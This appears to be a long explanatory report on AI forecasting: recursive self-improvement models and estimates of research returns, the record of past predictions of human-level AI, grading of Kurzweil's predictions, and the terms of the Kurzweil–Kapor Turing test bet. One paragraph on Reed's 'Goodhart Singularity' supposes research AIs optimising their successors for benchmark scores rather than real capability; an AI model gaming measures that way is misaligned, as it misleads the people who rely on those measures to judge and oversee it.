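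The model assumes a fixed number of chips, a constant r through all thirty doublings, and AI that can do every part of the research. Ord points out that because it measures efficiency rather than intelligence, it models a labour explosion, with ever more AI researchers who are no cleverer than before. He considers it something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

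### Published estimates of r

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. It assumes that both triple every year, so r is about 1. Tripling every year means doubling every seven and a half months. At that rate, a billionfold gain would take nineteen years.

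That is almost exactly the gap between the two forecasts. But the tripling required research effort to triple too. Companies achieved this by hiring more people and buying more chips, which they can't keep doing for nineteen years. AI would have to supply most of the growth in effort. The forecasts are therefore compatible with AI that maintains the present pace of research but doesn't speed it up.

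The estimate of r depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving, for which Cunningham and colleagues list several figures. In the table, research effort triples each year, as they assume, and the first doubling again takes a year.

| What the estimate of algorithmic progress covers | Yearly gain | Implied r | Time for a billionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, the main early stage of training, at the largest scale | 2.5 times | 0.83 | About 420 years |
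| Pretraining, the figure they use | 3 times | 1 | 30 years |
| All stages of development, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 1.14 | 11 years |
| All stages of development, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 | 3.3 years |

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and eighteen others give higher values in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper. According to 董, in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a report on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, they cite a study of three areas of AI research with central estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that if AI did all the research and returns stayed that high, progress could become ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

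If the simple model continued past that point, S would become infinite about two months later, whatever the exact value of r. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes this would happen. The usual view is that such a curve might fit for a while before some limit takes over. This makes the model a poor guide to a billionfold gain, because most of the thirty doublings would come after the point where people expect it to fail.

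### How short can a cycle get?

One such limit is what Ord calls the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop of AI building better AI. He compares the loop to a microphone placed near its speaker. The sound has to travel back to the microphone before the volume can rise again, so the noise grows in steps. In AI, each step can last months or years.

He shows that growth can't become infinite on any particular date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, no matter how much each generation improves on the last. If every cycle takes at least a month, for example, there are at most twelve cycles in a year, and each adds a finite amount. The forty-minute doubling in the first table would therefore require developers to design, train and test a new generation in less than an hour, unless each generation brought far more than a doubling.

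Ord thinks it is very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some improvement loops are extremely short, because an AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds. But he expects those gains to run out quickly unless the model itself improves. Improving pretraining takes months, and designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades.

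He finds it plausible that progress would speed up as AI took over from people, settle into a faster but steady exponential, and eventually level off. During the steady phase, a billionfold gain could take two and a half years with a doubling every month, or twenty years with a doubling every eight months. The slower pace is no faster than human researchers already achieve, so the minimum time per AI generation would have to be very long to explain Gawdat's gap by itself.

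A limit on how efficient algorithms can become could explain a longer gap, or mean that a billionfold gain never happens. Cunningham and colleagues mention that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is only nine and a half doublings, and nobody knows whether another twenty are possible. Some components have obvious limits, such as a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity and so can become at most twice as efficient.

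### Experiments, chips and factories

AI researchers would need computing power for experiments as well as for thinking. Epoch AI's estimates, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, suggest that about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. A million new researchers with no additional chips would wait a long time to test their ideas. But better researchers might choose more informative experiments. An attempt to measure how well extra labour can replace extra experiments was inconclusive.

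Progress could also stall on whichever part of the work AI can't improve. Suppose two steps of training each use half the computing. If AI cuts the computing for one step to almost nothing and leaves the other unchanged, training becomes only about twice as efficient overall. Cunningham and colleagues expect such bottlenecks to produce "growth spurts", in which AI progress accelerates for a while and then slows down.

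Some evidence suggests that better algorithms help mainly when developers also train larger models. In that case, a fixed stock of chips would eventually stop the software from getting more capable, however good the algorithms were. But developers have been buying more chips every year, so they have had little reason to look for algorithms that work well without more chips. Past progress may therefore be a poor guide to how much better algorithms could improve software on a fixed stock of chips.

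Forethought suggests that if software alone can't keep accelerating, AI could still design better chips and, with robots, manufacture more of them. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from 80,000 Hours, suggests that loops other than the software one might take five to twenty years instead of a few months. This is the best argument for a gap like Kurzweil's or Gawdat's, because factories take years to build even with brilliant designers.

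Davidson and colleagues' 2026 model combines these effects. Better AI earns more money, which pays for chips and data, which make the AI better still. The strengths of the software loop and the economic loops add together, so progress can accelerate even if none of them would be strong enough alone. Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loops to be slower, though, and investors would have to keep funding them. Local opposition could also delay them. It led to the cancellation of at least twenty American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

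### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Anthropic reported that its AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors cite this as evidence that AI is rapidly taking over the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes a timeline of the company's development that ends with agents that could build and train their successors, a stage dated only "20XX?".

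If AI did its 26% share of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. On the same assumption, a tenfold speed-up would require AI to do 90% of the work. In practice AI also helps people with their share, which may be why METR's October assessment attributed a larger speed-up to AI at Anthropic. If AI's share kept growing as it did between March and August, it would soon reach 90%.

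Cunningham and colleagues calculated whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself, meaning that progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips. This requires:

r × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, set r to 1 and estimate the last term at about 6.5. The middle term then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must make research about 15% more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

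They estimate the actual figure at about 9%. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's employees have since reported a fourfold gain, which comes to 9% per point. This estimate is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and engineers' labour is only one input to research. But the gain per point also seems to be rising, so the average since early 2025 may understate what the latest models add.

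Their conclusion also depends on r. With an r of 1.9, the top of the range in the Hinton paper, the threshold falls to about 8%, so even 9% would be enough. Two of the economists wrote in a METR research note that the calibration was "very loose" and that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The most optimistic evidence comes from AI companies. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with its researchers' and found that Claude Mythos Preview's were better 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. That growth shows how much the company values the agents, but it doesn't measure what the research produces.

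Naam objects that OpenAI's agents do much worse at real research than the projections imply. That is a good reason to doubt that a takeoff is imminent, but it is weaker evidence about how fast one would go, because a takeoff would begin only once AI was good enough to do the research.

The Hinton paper doesn't treat an intelligence explosion as certain either. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the paper cautions that limited hardware, work that is hard to automate and diminishing returns could slow or prevent one. The paper's summary nevertheless says preliminary evidence suggests the feedback could overcome such obstacles.

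### Faster research may not mean smarter AI in general

AI might become extremely good at AI research without becoming extremely good at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the feedback to continue. They think that in the near term, acceleration is more likely in checkable work, such as software and mathematics, than in messier fields.

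In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) likewise argues that automating research isn't enough to produce superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people target it. If AI systems that do research optimized their successors for benchmark scores, they could produce enormous gains on the benchmarks and much smaller ones elsewhere.

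Ord similarly argues that an AI with an infinite time horizon would complete the kinds of task in METR's suite with perfect reliability, but might still learn slowly from new experience or lack creativity. So some measures of AI could rise sharply soon after 2029 while machines remained worse than people at other things. Gawdat's claim that AI will be a billion times smarter "in everything" would require broad progress.

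But narrow progress could spill over into other fields. Cunningham and colleagues imagine an AI that, while trying to raise a benchmark score, discovers how to learn from far fewer examples. That would help in every field where data is scarce, including many messy ones.

### What forecasters and researchers expect

In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, forecasters estimated the chance that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would become three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, because an AI could build a successor without doing it much faster than people do.

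None of these questions was about how long a billionfold gain would take. Müller and Bostrom's respondents thought machines would probably far surpass people within thirty years of matching them, but they were considering a much smaller lead. The *AI 2027* scenario goes from automated coding to superintelligence in a single year, and it doesn't require a billionfold gain either. If AI reached human level in 2029, it could be superhuman by 2031 and still not be close to a billion times smarter than any person in 2049.

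## How accurate have past predictions of this kind been?

Past predictions of human-level AI have mostly been poor. Several founders of AI research expected machines to match people before the end of the twentieth century. Independent graders judged only about a quarter of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 to be even weakly true. More recently, researchers have often underestimated the pace of progress, and AI has learned to write and program years before they expected.

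### The founders' predictions

Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, tracked down the original texts of many early predictions and read them in context. The best known is by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research. He said in 1960 that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". (Writers often date this to 1965.)

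In the same passage, Simon said that people would keep the jobs in which they had the greatest comparative advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore isn't sure that Simon was predicting human-level AI. But Simon was wrong even on a generous reading, because the machines of 1980 couldn't do most of the work in an ordinary office. In a 1957 talk, he had also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

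Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, made vaguer predictions. In 1961, at 33, he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime"; he died in 2016. In 1967 he was convinced that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that deadline passed in the 1990s. By 1982, according to American Heritage, Minsky was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

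Minsky may never have made the most extreme forecast attributed to him. In the *Life* magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, and expecting its powers to be "incalculable" within months of that. Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal.

Darrach was an unreliable reporter. He misspelled the robot's name, Shakey, in his title, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot could travel around the Moon for months without instructions, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said that Darrach had described things he never saw and had made up many quotations. Minsky disowned the 1970 quotation, and lists of AI's failed predictions that include it should at least mention this.

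I. J. Good's predictions are easier to assess because he gave numbers and revised them. In 1959 he guessed that it would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", to develop a really useful artificial brain, which put the date between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978, after somebody had spent roughly $500 million on the machine. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than the date he had given eight years before.

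| Forecaster | Year of forecast | What would happen | Latest date the forecast allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 |
| Good | 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 1989 |
| Simon | 1960 | Machines can do any work a person can | 1980 |
| Good | 1962 | An intelligence explosion | 1978 |
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | 2000 |
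| Minsky | 1967 | The problem of AI is substantially solved | 1990s |
| Good | 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 2004 |
| Moravec | 1988 | Humanlike performance from a $10,000 computer | 2028 |

Hans Moravec's forecast in the last row hasn't come due yet. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) recalls that he had earlier predicted human competence within twenty years, on computers costing millions of dollars. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he "rescheduled" it for personal computers in forty years. He later raised his estimate of the brain's computing power to 100 trillion operations per second. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he explains that the cost of computing had also fallen faster than he had expected, so a $1,000 machine would still reach the new target by about 2030.

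Moravec's hardware forecast has done much better than Kurzweil's. At the prices Epoch AI measured, $1,000 worth of AI chips reaches 100 trillion operations per second during 2026, about four years ahead of Moravec's schedule. This comparison treats each of his operations as equal to one chip operation on 16-bit numbers. Whether humanlike performance follows by 2028 depends on software, as it does in Kurzweil's forecast.

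Moravec and Kurzweil at least avoided one of the founders' mistakes by asking how much computing a brain does. Few of the early optimists seem to have asked this, and if they had, they would probably have given much later dates. In 1961 Minsky thought it possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times faster than that machine.

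### Not everyone believed them

Not all the experts of the time shared this optimism. At the 1961 discussion where Minsky talked about the IBM 704, he also bet that such a machine could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who admitted he was no computer expert, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

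Muehlhauser thinks the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was largely right, and for roughly the right reasons, in his 1965 critique of the AI methods of the day. AI researchers hardly responded to it, and often misrepresented it when they did.

Donald Michie's 1972 survey of computer scientists gives a better idea of general opinion than a few famous quotations. Twenty-seven percent of respondents expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. The 50 years ended in 2022 without such computers, so the majority who expected them by then were too early, and the 42% were right that it would take longer.

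After the early 1970s, most researchers became wary of giving dates. A second AI boom came in the early 1980s, but Muehlhauser thinks it was mainly about expert systems, which are programs that apply specialists' rules to narrow problems such as configuring computer orders. The collection of predictions he examined contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI made from 1971 to 1992. Moravec made two and the AI scientist David Waltz made one, all by extrapolating computing power to the level of a brain. Kurzweil used the same method years later in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

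### Ninety-five predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) looked for patterns in a much larger set of predictions. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

Armstrong turned each prediction into a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, and if someone gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. If someone gave a date only for superintelligence or some partial form of AI, he used that date unchanged. These choices can matter a lot. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that people who say "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same thing, but the midpoint rule could put their predictions 50 years apart.

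Predictions often differed from one another by fifty years. The most common choice, made in 34 of the 95 predictions, was a date 16 to 25 years ahead. One suggested explanation is that a date about twenty years away makes forecasters' work sound relevant but is unlikely to be proved wrong during their careers. Good's three dated guesses, at 20, 16 and 24 years ahead, all fit this pattern. Kurzweil's 2029 was thirty years away in 1999, and Gawdat's 2049 was 28 years away when his book came out, so neither fits.

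Armstrong and Sotala also argued that nobody should expect experts to be good at predicting human-level AI. People develop reliable judgement when they make similar decisions repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. A chess player gets this feedback after every game, but someone who predicts human-level AI gets it only once, perhaps after decades. They added that progress is easier to predict when it needs only steady work than when it needs a new idea. People who forecast that computers will be intelligent once they reach a certain speed assume that no new idea is needed, and they often don't defend that assumption.

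#### The error about experts

Armstrong and Sotala's most striking result, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's, came from a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether a person was an expert. It did have a column for how each person had arrived at the prediction, and 62 predictions were labelled "expert authority", exactly the number Armstrong and Sotala had reported as coming from experts.

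An AI researcher who gave reasons for a date could therefore be classed as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on AI researchers could be classed as an expert. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong then redid part of the analysis, grouping people by what they worked on. The table combines his percentages with AI Impacts' median dates for predictions made since 2000.

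| Group | Predictions 10–25 years ahead | Predictions over 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups now look quite different, although the medians are based on only 41 predictions, including six from futurists and six from "others". In AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, futurists are about as optimistic as the researchers who work on general AI. This doesn't show which group knows more, because people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, and may have been optimistic before they became experts.

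#### What AI Impacts found

AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and a few entries that weren't about general AI from the data, which left 65 predictions. Those made before and after 2000 look similar in how far ahead they put human-level AI. The exceptions are the six made before 1980, which all put it less than 30 years away, when the median for the whole set was 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, there would be only a 1.6% chance of all six doing so, so the field's founders were probably unusually optimistic.

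Armstrong and Sotala also compared the 15 predictions that had already failed with the rest. The two sets looked alike, so the two researchers suspected that the newer predictions suffered from the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why the similarity doesn't imply this.

Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, people divided their predictions equally between 10, 20 and 30 years ahead. By the end of 2010, all the predictions from 1980 have failed, along with the 10- and 20-year predictions from 1990 and the 10-year predictions from 2000. Half of the failures are 10-year predictions and only a sixth are 30-year ones, even though people's habits never changed. When habits stay the same, failed predictions are always shorter than average. If the failed predictions have the same mix of lengths as the full set, the newer predictions must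 differ from the older ones.

The whole collection is also small and lopsided. *Forecasting AI Progress* cites an estimate that there were around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI by 2018. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 predictions in AI Impacts' version came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who got to know one another in the 1990s, and a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012.

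People who volunteer a prediction also tend to give earlier dates than similar people who answer a survey. AI Impacts puts the difference at roughly a decade, though it varies a lot and is close to zero for some groups. We would expect this difference if people with exciting forecasts are keener to publish them. It matters when comparing Kurzweil's or Gawdat's dates with a survey median, because those dates became famous partly for being early.

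### Do people predict AI just in time for themselves?

People often suspect that forecasts like Kurzweil's express a hope of escaping death. Pattie Maes of MIT collected public predictions of when people would be able to download their minds into computers, and compared the dates with the years in which the forecasters would turn seventy. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, they matched in every case. The journalist Joel Garreau noticed a similar hope among people who wrote about the singularity. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, the writer Kevin Kelly turned their observations into a law that most favourable predictions about future technology fall on the latest date the forecaster could still be alive.

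Maes's data no longer exist, so nobody can check them. Armstrong and Sotala tested the Maes-Garreau law on 55 predictions of human-level AI for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. Only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* instead tests whether predictions vary with age. If people expect AI to arrive at the end of their own lives, a 70-year-old should give a much earlier date than a 30-year-old. The correlation between age and the predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero. Together these tests are fairly good evidence that the law doesn't hold for human-level AI.

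AI Impacts adds that the law might still hold for predictions of mind uploading or the singularity, since those could save a person's life more directly. Kurzweil's singularity is a merger with machines, so his prediction is an obvious candidate. He was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045, close to the limit the law describes. But a single match could easily be a coincidence, and the errors in the calculation he published for the date are a better reason to doubt it than his age.

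### Kurzweil's grades

Kurzweil has made far more checkable predictions than almost anyone else in the field, and in 2010 he graded many of them himself. His *How My Predictions Are Faring* reviews all 147 predictions for 2009 that he counted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. According to Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur who co-founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, 115 were correct and 12 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two, for a total of 86% (quoted in Luu, *Futurist predictions*). Counting only the 115 gives 78%.

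Diamandis gave these figures in an article whose title stated that the singularity would happen by 2029. Kurzweil predicts the singularity in 2045, so the article used his reputation for accuracy to support a claim he hasn't made.

Kurzweil had previously counted only 108 predictions for 2009 in the same book. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he graded 89 of them entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, or 94% in total. The predictions come from a chapter of prose, so the score depends on how the text is divided into separate predictions.

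Independent graders have been harsher than Kurzweil himself. Armstrong organized two rounds of grading by volunteers. *Assessing Kurzweil* presents the results of the first, in which volunteers rated his predictions for 2009 less accurate than he had. For the second round, on his predictions for 2019, 46 people volunteered and 34 sent in grades. Twenty-four of them graded all 105 predictions, and the 34 made 3,078 judgements in total. The percentages come from Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* and add up to 101 because of rounding.

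| Grade for the 2019 predictions | Share |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 52% |

These results were considerably worse than the volunteers' grades for 2009. Some decline was likely, since Kurzweil was looking twenty years ahead instead of ten. But his 86% isn't directly comparable with the volunteers' 24%, because the predictions, graders and standards all differed.

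#### Why graders disagree

Graders can disagree partly because many of the predictions contain several claims. For example, Kurzweil predicted that massively parallel neural networks and genetic algorithms would be in wide use. Neural networks are now widely used, but genetic algorithms, which improve programs by imitating natural selection, never became nearly as important. A lenient grader might call this prediction mostly true, while a strict one would call it false.

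The standard for grading partly correct predictions can greatly change the score. When Armstrong graded some of Kurzweil's predictions himself, he accepted a prediction as "weakly true" if most of it was sound, and gave Kurzweil more than 50%. A reader who required every part to be basically right gave him only 10 to 20%.

Vague wording leaves even more room for disagreement. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), a blogger's list of his errors, includes the prediction that computers would be largely invisible and embedded everywhere, such as in furniture, clothing, jewellery and bodies. By 2019 many people wore a computer on their wrist and some had one in their chest to regulate their heartbeat, but hardly anyone had one in a chair. A reader can count the prediction as a success only by taking "everywhere" loosely.

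A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggests that vagueness may also have lowered Kurzweil's score unfairly. Graders who misunderstand a prediction are effectively grading a random one, and most random predictions turn out false. This is a reasonable point about obscure sentences, but many of his failed predictions for 2019 are quite clear. He predicted that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images so realistic that people could mistake a caller for someone in the room. He also predicted that a fully convincing artificial sense of touch would be widely available.

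#### A prediction with a number in it

The blogger's first example is the most relevant to the dates, because it concerns the price of computing. Kurzweil had predicted that by 2019 a computer costing about $6,000 would perform 20 million billion calculations per second, which was then his estimate for a human brain. The blogger compares this with an Apple computer that performed 11 trillion operations per second and cost more than $10,000, and says it was about 1,000 times too slow. It was in fact about 1,800 times too slow, before allowing for the higher price.

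AI chips are a fairer comparison than an office computer, since they do far more arithmetic for the money. But at the prices Epoch measured, $6,000 worth of them in 2019 would still have been roughly 400 times too slow for the prediction to be right.

Graders also have to use the right number. Someone who relied on The Christian Science Monitor's mistaken figure for the brain's speed would have marked the prediction as a success.

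#### Better on software than on hardware

Another commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, who had also graded the earlier predictions, thought Kurzweil overestimated how much hardware and biology would change but did much better on software. Speech recognition, translation apps good enough for ordinary conversation and glasses that caption live speech had become real only in the previous few years. The commenter doubted that anyone could have predicted them in 1999 by extending the methods of the time. Many of Kurzweil's failed predictions were about virtual reality.

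That is encouraging for the 2029 forecast, which is mostly about software, but less so for a date that depends on the price of computing. The record can't settle whether either date is right, because nearly all the graded predictions are about particular products and skills, and a machine that can pass for a person is a much bigger step than a translation app.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Shannon noticed in 1963 that forecasters tend to extend the past in a straight line while technology grows exponentially, which makes their forecasts "far too conservative". He added that they miss sudden changes, predicting faster trains but overlooking aeroplanes. Language models seem to have been one such change.

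Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists when surveyed researchers predicted AI would gain particular skills, alongside the year it gained each one. The table shows some of the largest errors in both directions and one forecast that was close.

| Skill | Forecast | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| Write Python code for simple algorithms, such as sorting a list | 2026 | 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert, if the answers are easy to find online | 2026 | 2022 |
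| Give good answers to questions with no definite correct answer | 2026 | 2022 |
| Answer easily searchable factoid questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2022 |
| Beat the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds* | 2020 | Not by the time of the article |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | Mid-2021 | Not by the time of the article |

The researchers' predicted dates were several years too late for writing and programming, and too early for folding laundry, so moving every date in the same direction would not have corrected both errors. This matters for any forecast that machines will surpass people at everything, such as Gawdat's, because the date depends on whichever skill takes machines the longest.

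Experts still seem to underestimate how quickly AI is gaining the skills that benchmarks measure. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The panel's forecast of METR's time horizon is one example. The panelists' broader views have changed only slightly. The institute reports that their mean forecast of AI's effect on society by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on Silver's scale between the panel's first survey and its eighth.

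Other forecasters have made smaller errors, or errors in the other direction. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with time horizons from six months to more than six years. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) mentions a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Two years later, people were complaining that nobody had predicted ChatGPT.

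### Does the date keep moving away?

In AI Impacts' surveys, the predicted date of human-level AI has moved earlier, contrary to the old joke that it is always twenty years away. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task within 45 years, and those surveyed at the end of 2024 gave them an even chance within about 18 years. Most of that change came after 2022.

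The new survey dates fall within the range forecasters have traditionally chosen, 16 to 25 years ahead. So does the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050, which was 24 years away when its panel answered. The researchers surveyed were more likely reacting to AI's sudden progress than simply returning to the traditional answer, because their forecasts changed a lot just after the release of ChatGPT.

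Forecasts can also move back and forth, as Kokotajlo's have. Frequent large changes suggest that the original range was too narrow.

### What a missed date does and doesn't imply

Until human-level AI exists, every predicted arrival date that passes will be wrong, however well the forecaster reasoned. The failure of all the earlier dates is therefore much weaker evidence against the next one than it sounds. Someone who predicted powered flight for 1890, 1895 and 1900 would have been wrong each time, but the Wright brothers flew three years after the last of those dates.

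A forecast that always puts human-level AI twenty years away can still be reasonable. Suppose there is a 3.4% chance each year that somebody will build human-level AI. The chance that it will be built within twenty years is then about 50%. If a year passes without it and the annual chance stays the same, the median date is still twenty years away. AI Impacts makes the general point that some reasonable forecasts look the same after time passes.

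The failed predictions still justify less confidence in any single year. Armstrong and Sotala recommend "dramatically increasing the uncertainty" in AI timelines. Their mistake about experts doesn't weaken that advice much, since forecasts that differ by fifty years can't all be reliable. More uncertainty means allowing for earlier dates as well as later ones. The founders' errors alone would suggest adding decades to a new forecast, but a researcher who had done that in 2016 would have been even more wrong about programming.

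In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) studied forecasts made at least ten years ahead to find out how accurate long-range forecasts generally are, and concluded that it was difficult to learn much. Forecasters often wrote too vaguely to be graded and didn't say how confident they were. It was also hard to tell whether a successful forecast had been difficult to make. Kurzweil's score has this last problem too, since predicting in 1999 that computers would be faster and smaller in 2009 required no special foresight.

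His 2029 forecast is better than most in this respect. Few people agreed with it in 1999, and he has kept the same year ever since instead of moving it back to stay twenty years away.

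## What would show that the 2029 forecast has come true?

Kurzweil's forecast has one precise test, set by a $20,000 bet he made with Mitch Kapor in 2002. Kurzweil wins if, before the end of 2029, an AI convinces judges in two-hour interviews that it is human. Nobody seems to have held that test yet, although AI has passed five-minute versions. AI hasn't met the broader definitions of human-level AI, and some people who think human-level AI has already arrived don't define it.

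### The terms of the bet

In *Bet 1*, Kapor (2002) predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil took the other side. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to Kurzweil's own foundation if Kurzweil wins.

Kurzweil and Kapor agreed on the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002). They and a third member with a middle position, or stand-ins for any of them, will form a committee to run the test. The committee will choose three judges and three "foils", people who compete with the computer to seem human. The judges must not know the foils. Each judge will exchange text messages with each of the four candidates for two hours, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. Neither the computer nor the foils have to tell the truth about themselves.

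To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as those of two of the three foils. The ranking matters because a judge could decide all four candidates were human but still find the computer the least convincing.

If the judges could not tell which candidate was the AI and ranked all four at random, the AI would meet the ranking requirement only 56% of the time. Every session includes at least three trials, but the rules don't specify how many of them the computer must pass. With random rankings in three trials, an AI would succeed 18% of the time if it had to meet the requirement in all three, and 92% of the time if it had to meet it only once. The committee still has to work out the detailed procedure, and the number of passes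 it requires could decide the bet.

The definition of a human may also cause problems. The judges and foils must be people without any enhancement from machine intelligence, and under the rules, using an external computer counts as an enhancement. Taken literally, this would exclude almost anyone with a smartphone, but the committee will presumably treat it as a ban on computer help during the test.

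### Why each man expected to win

Kapor argued that having a body, senses and emotions shapes everything people think and talk about. He thought most of what people learn this way is tacit knowledge, which they never write down. Kurzweil expected AI to learn by reading, but Kapor thought a machine educated that way would be like a savant, with an impressive store of facts and obvious gaps. He could imagine a computer getting a perfect score on a college entrance exam, but he didn't think it could fool a smart judge who was "bent on exposing it".

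In his half of *Bet 1*, Kurzweil relied mainly on the same trends in hardware and brain research as in his books. He also defended the test itself, because he thought no set of tricks simpler than human intelligence would let a machine pass a properly designed version, where the conversation can jump from any subject to any other. He admitted that the machine has a harder job than the human foils, because it has to invent a life and keep the details consistent, while they can talk about their own lives.

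Kapor's main argument is much weaker now than it was in 2002. Language models learned from text to talk fluently about tastes, embarrassment and grief, so people have apparently written down far more of their tacit knowledge than he thought. But his prediction was about a determined judge, and the judges in most experiments so far have had little reason to try hard.

### The five-minute tests

The best-known experiments are by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego. In the first, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), each participant talked for five minutes to a single partner, either a person or an AI. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people to be human 67% of the time.

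The next experiment was harder for the machines because the judges could compare each one directly with a person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 students and 158 online workers. Each judge chatted with a person and an AI at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. The table shows the results of 1,023 games. If the judges were guessing, we would expect a score of 50%.

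| AI system | How often judges chose it over the real person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, with a persona | 56% |
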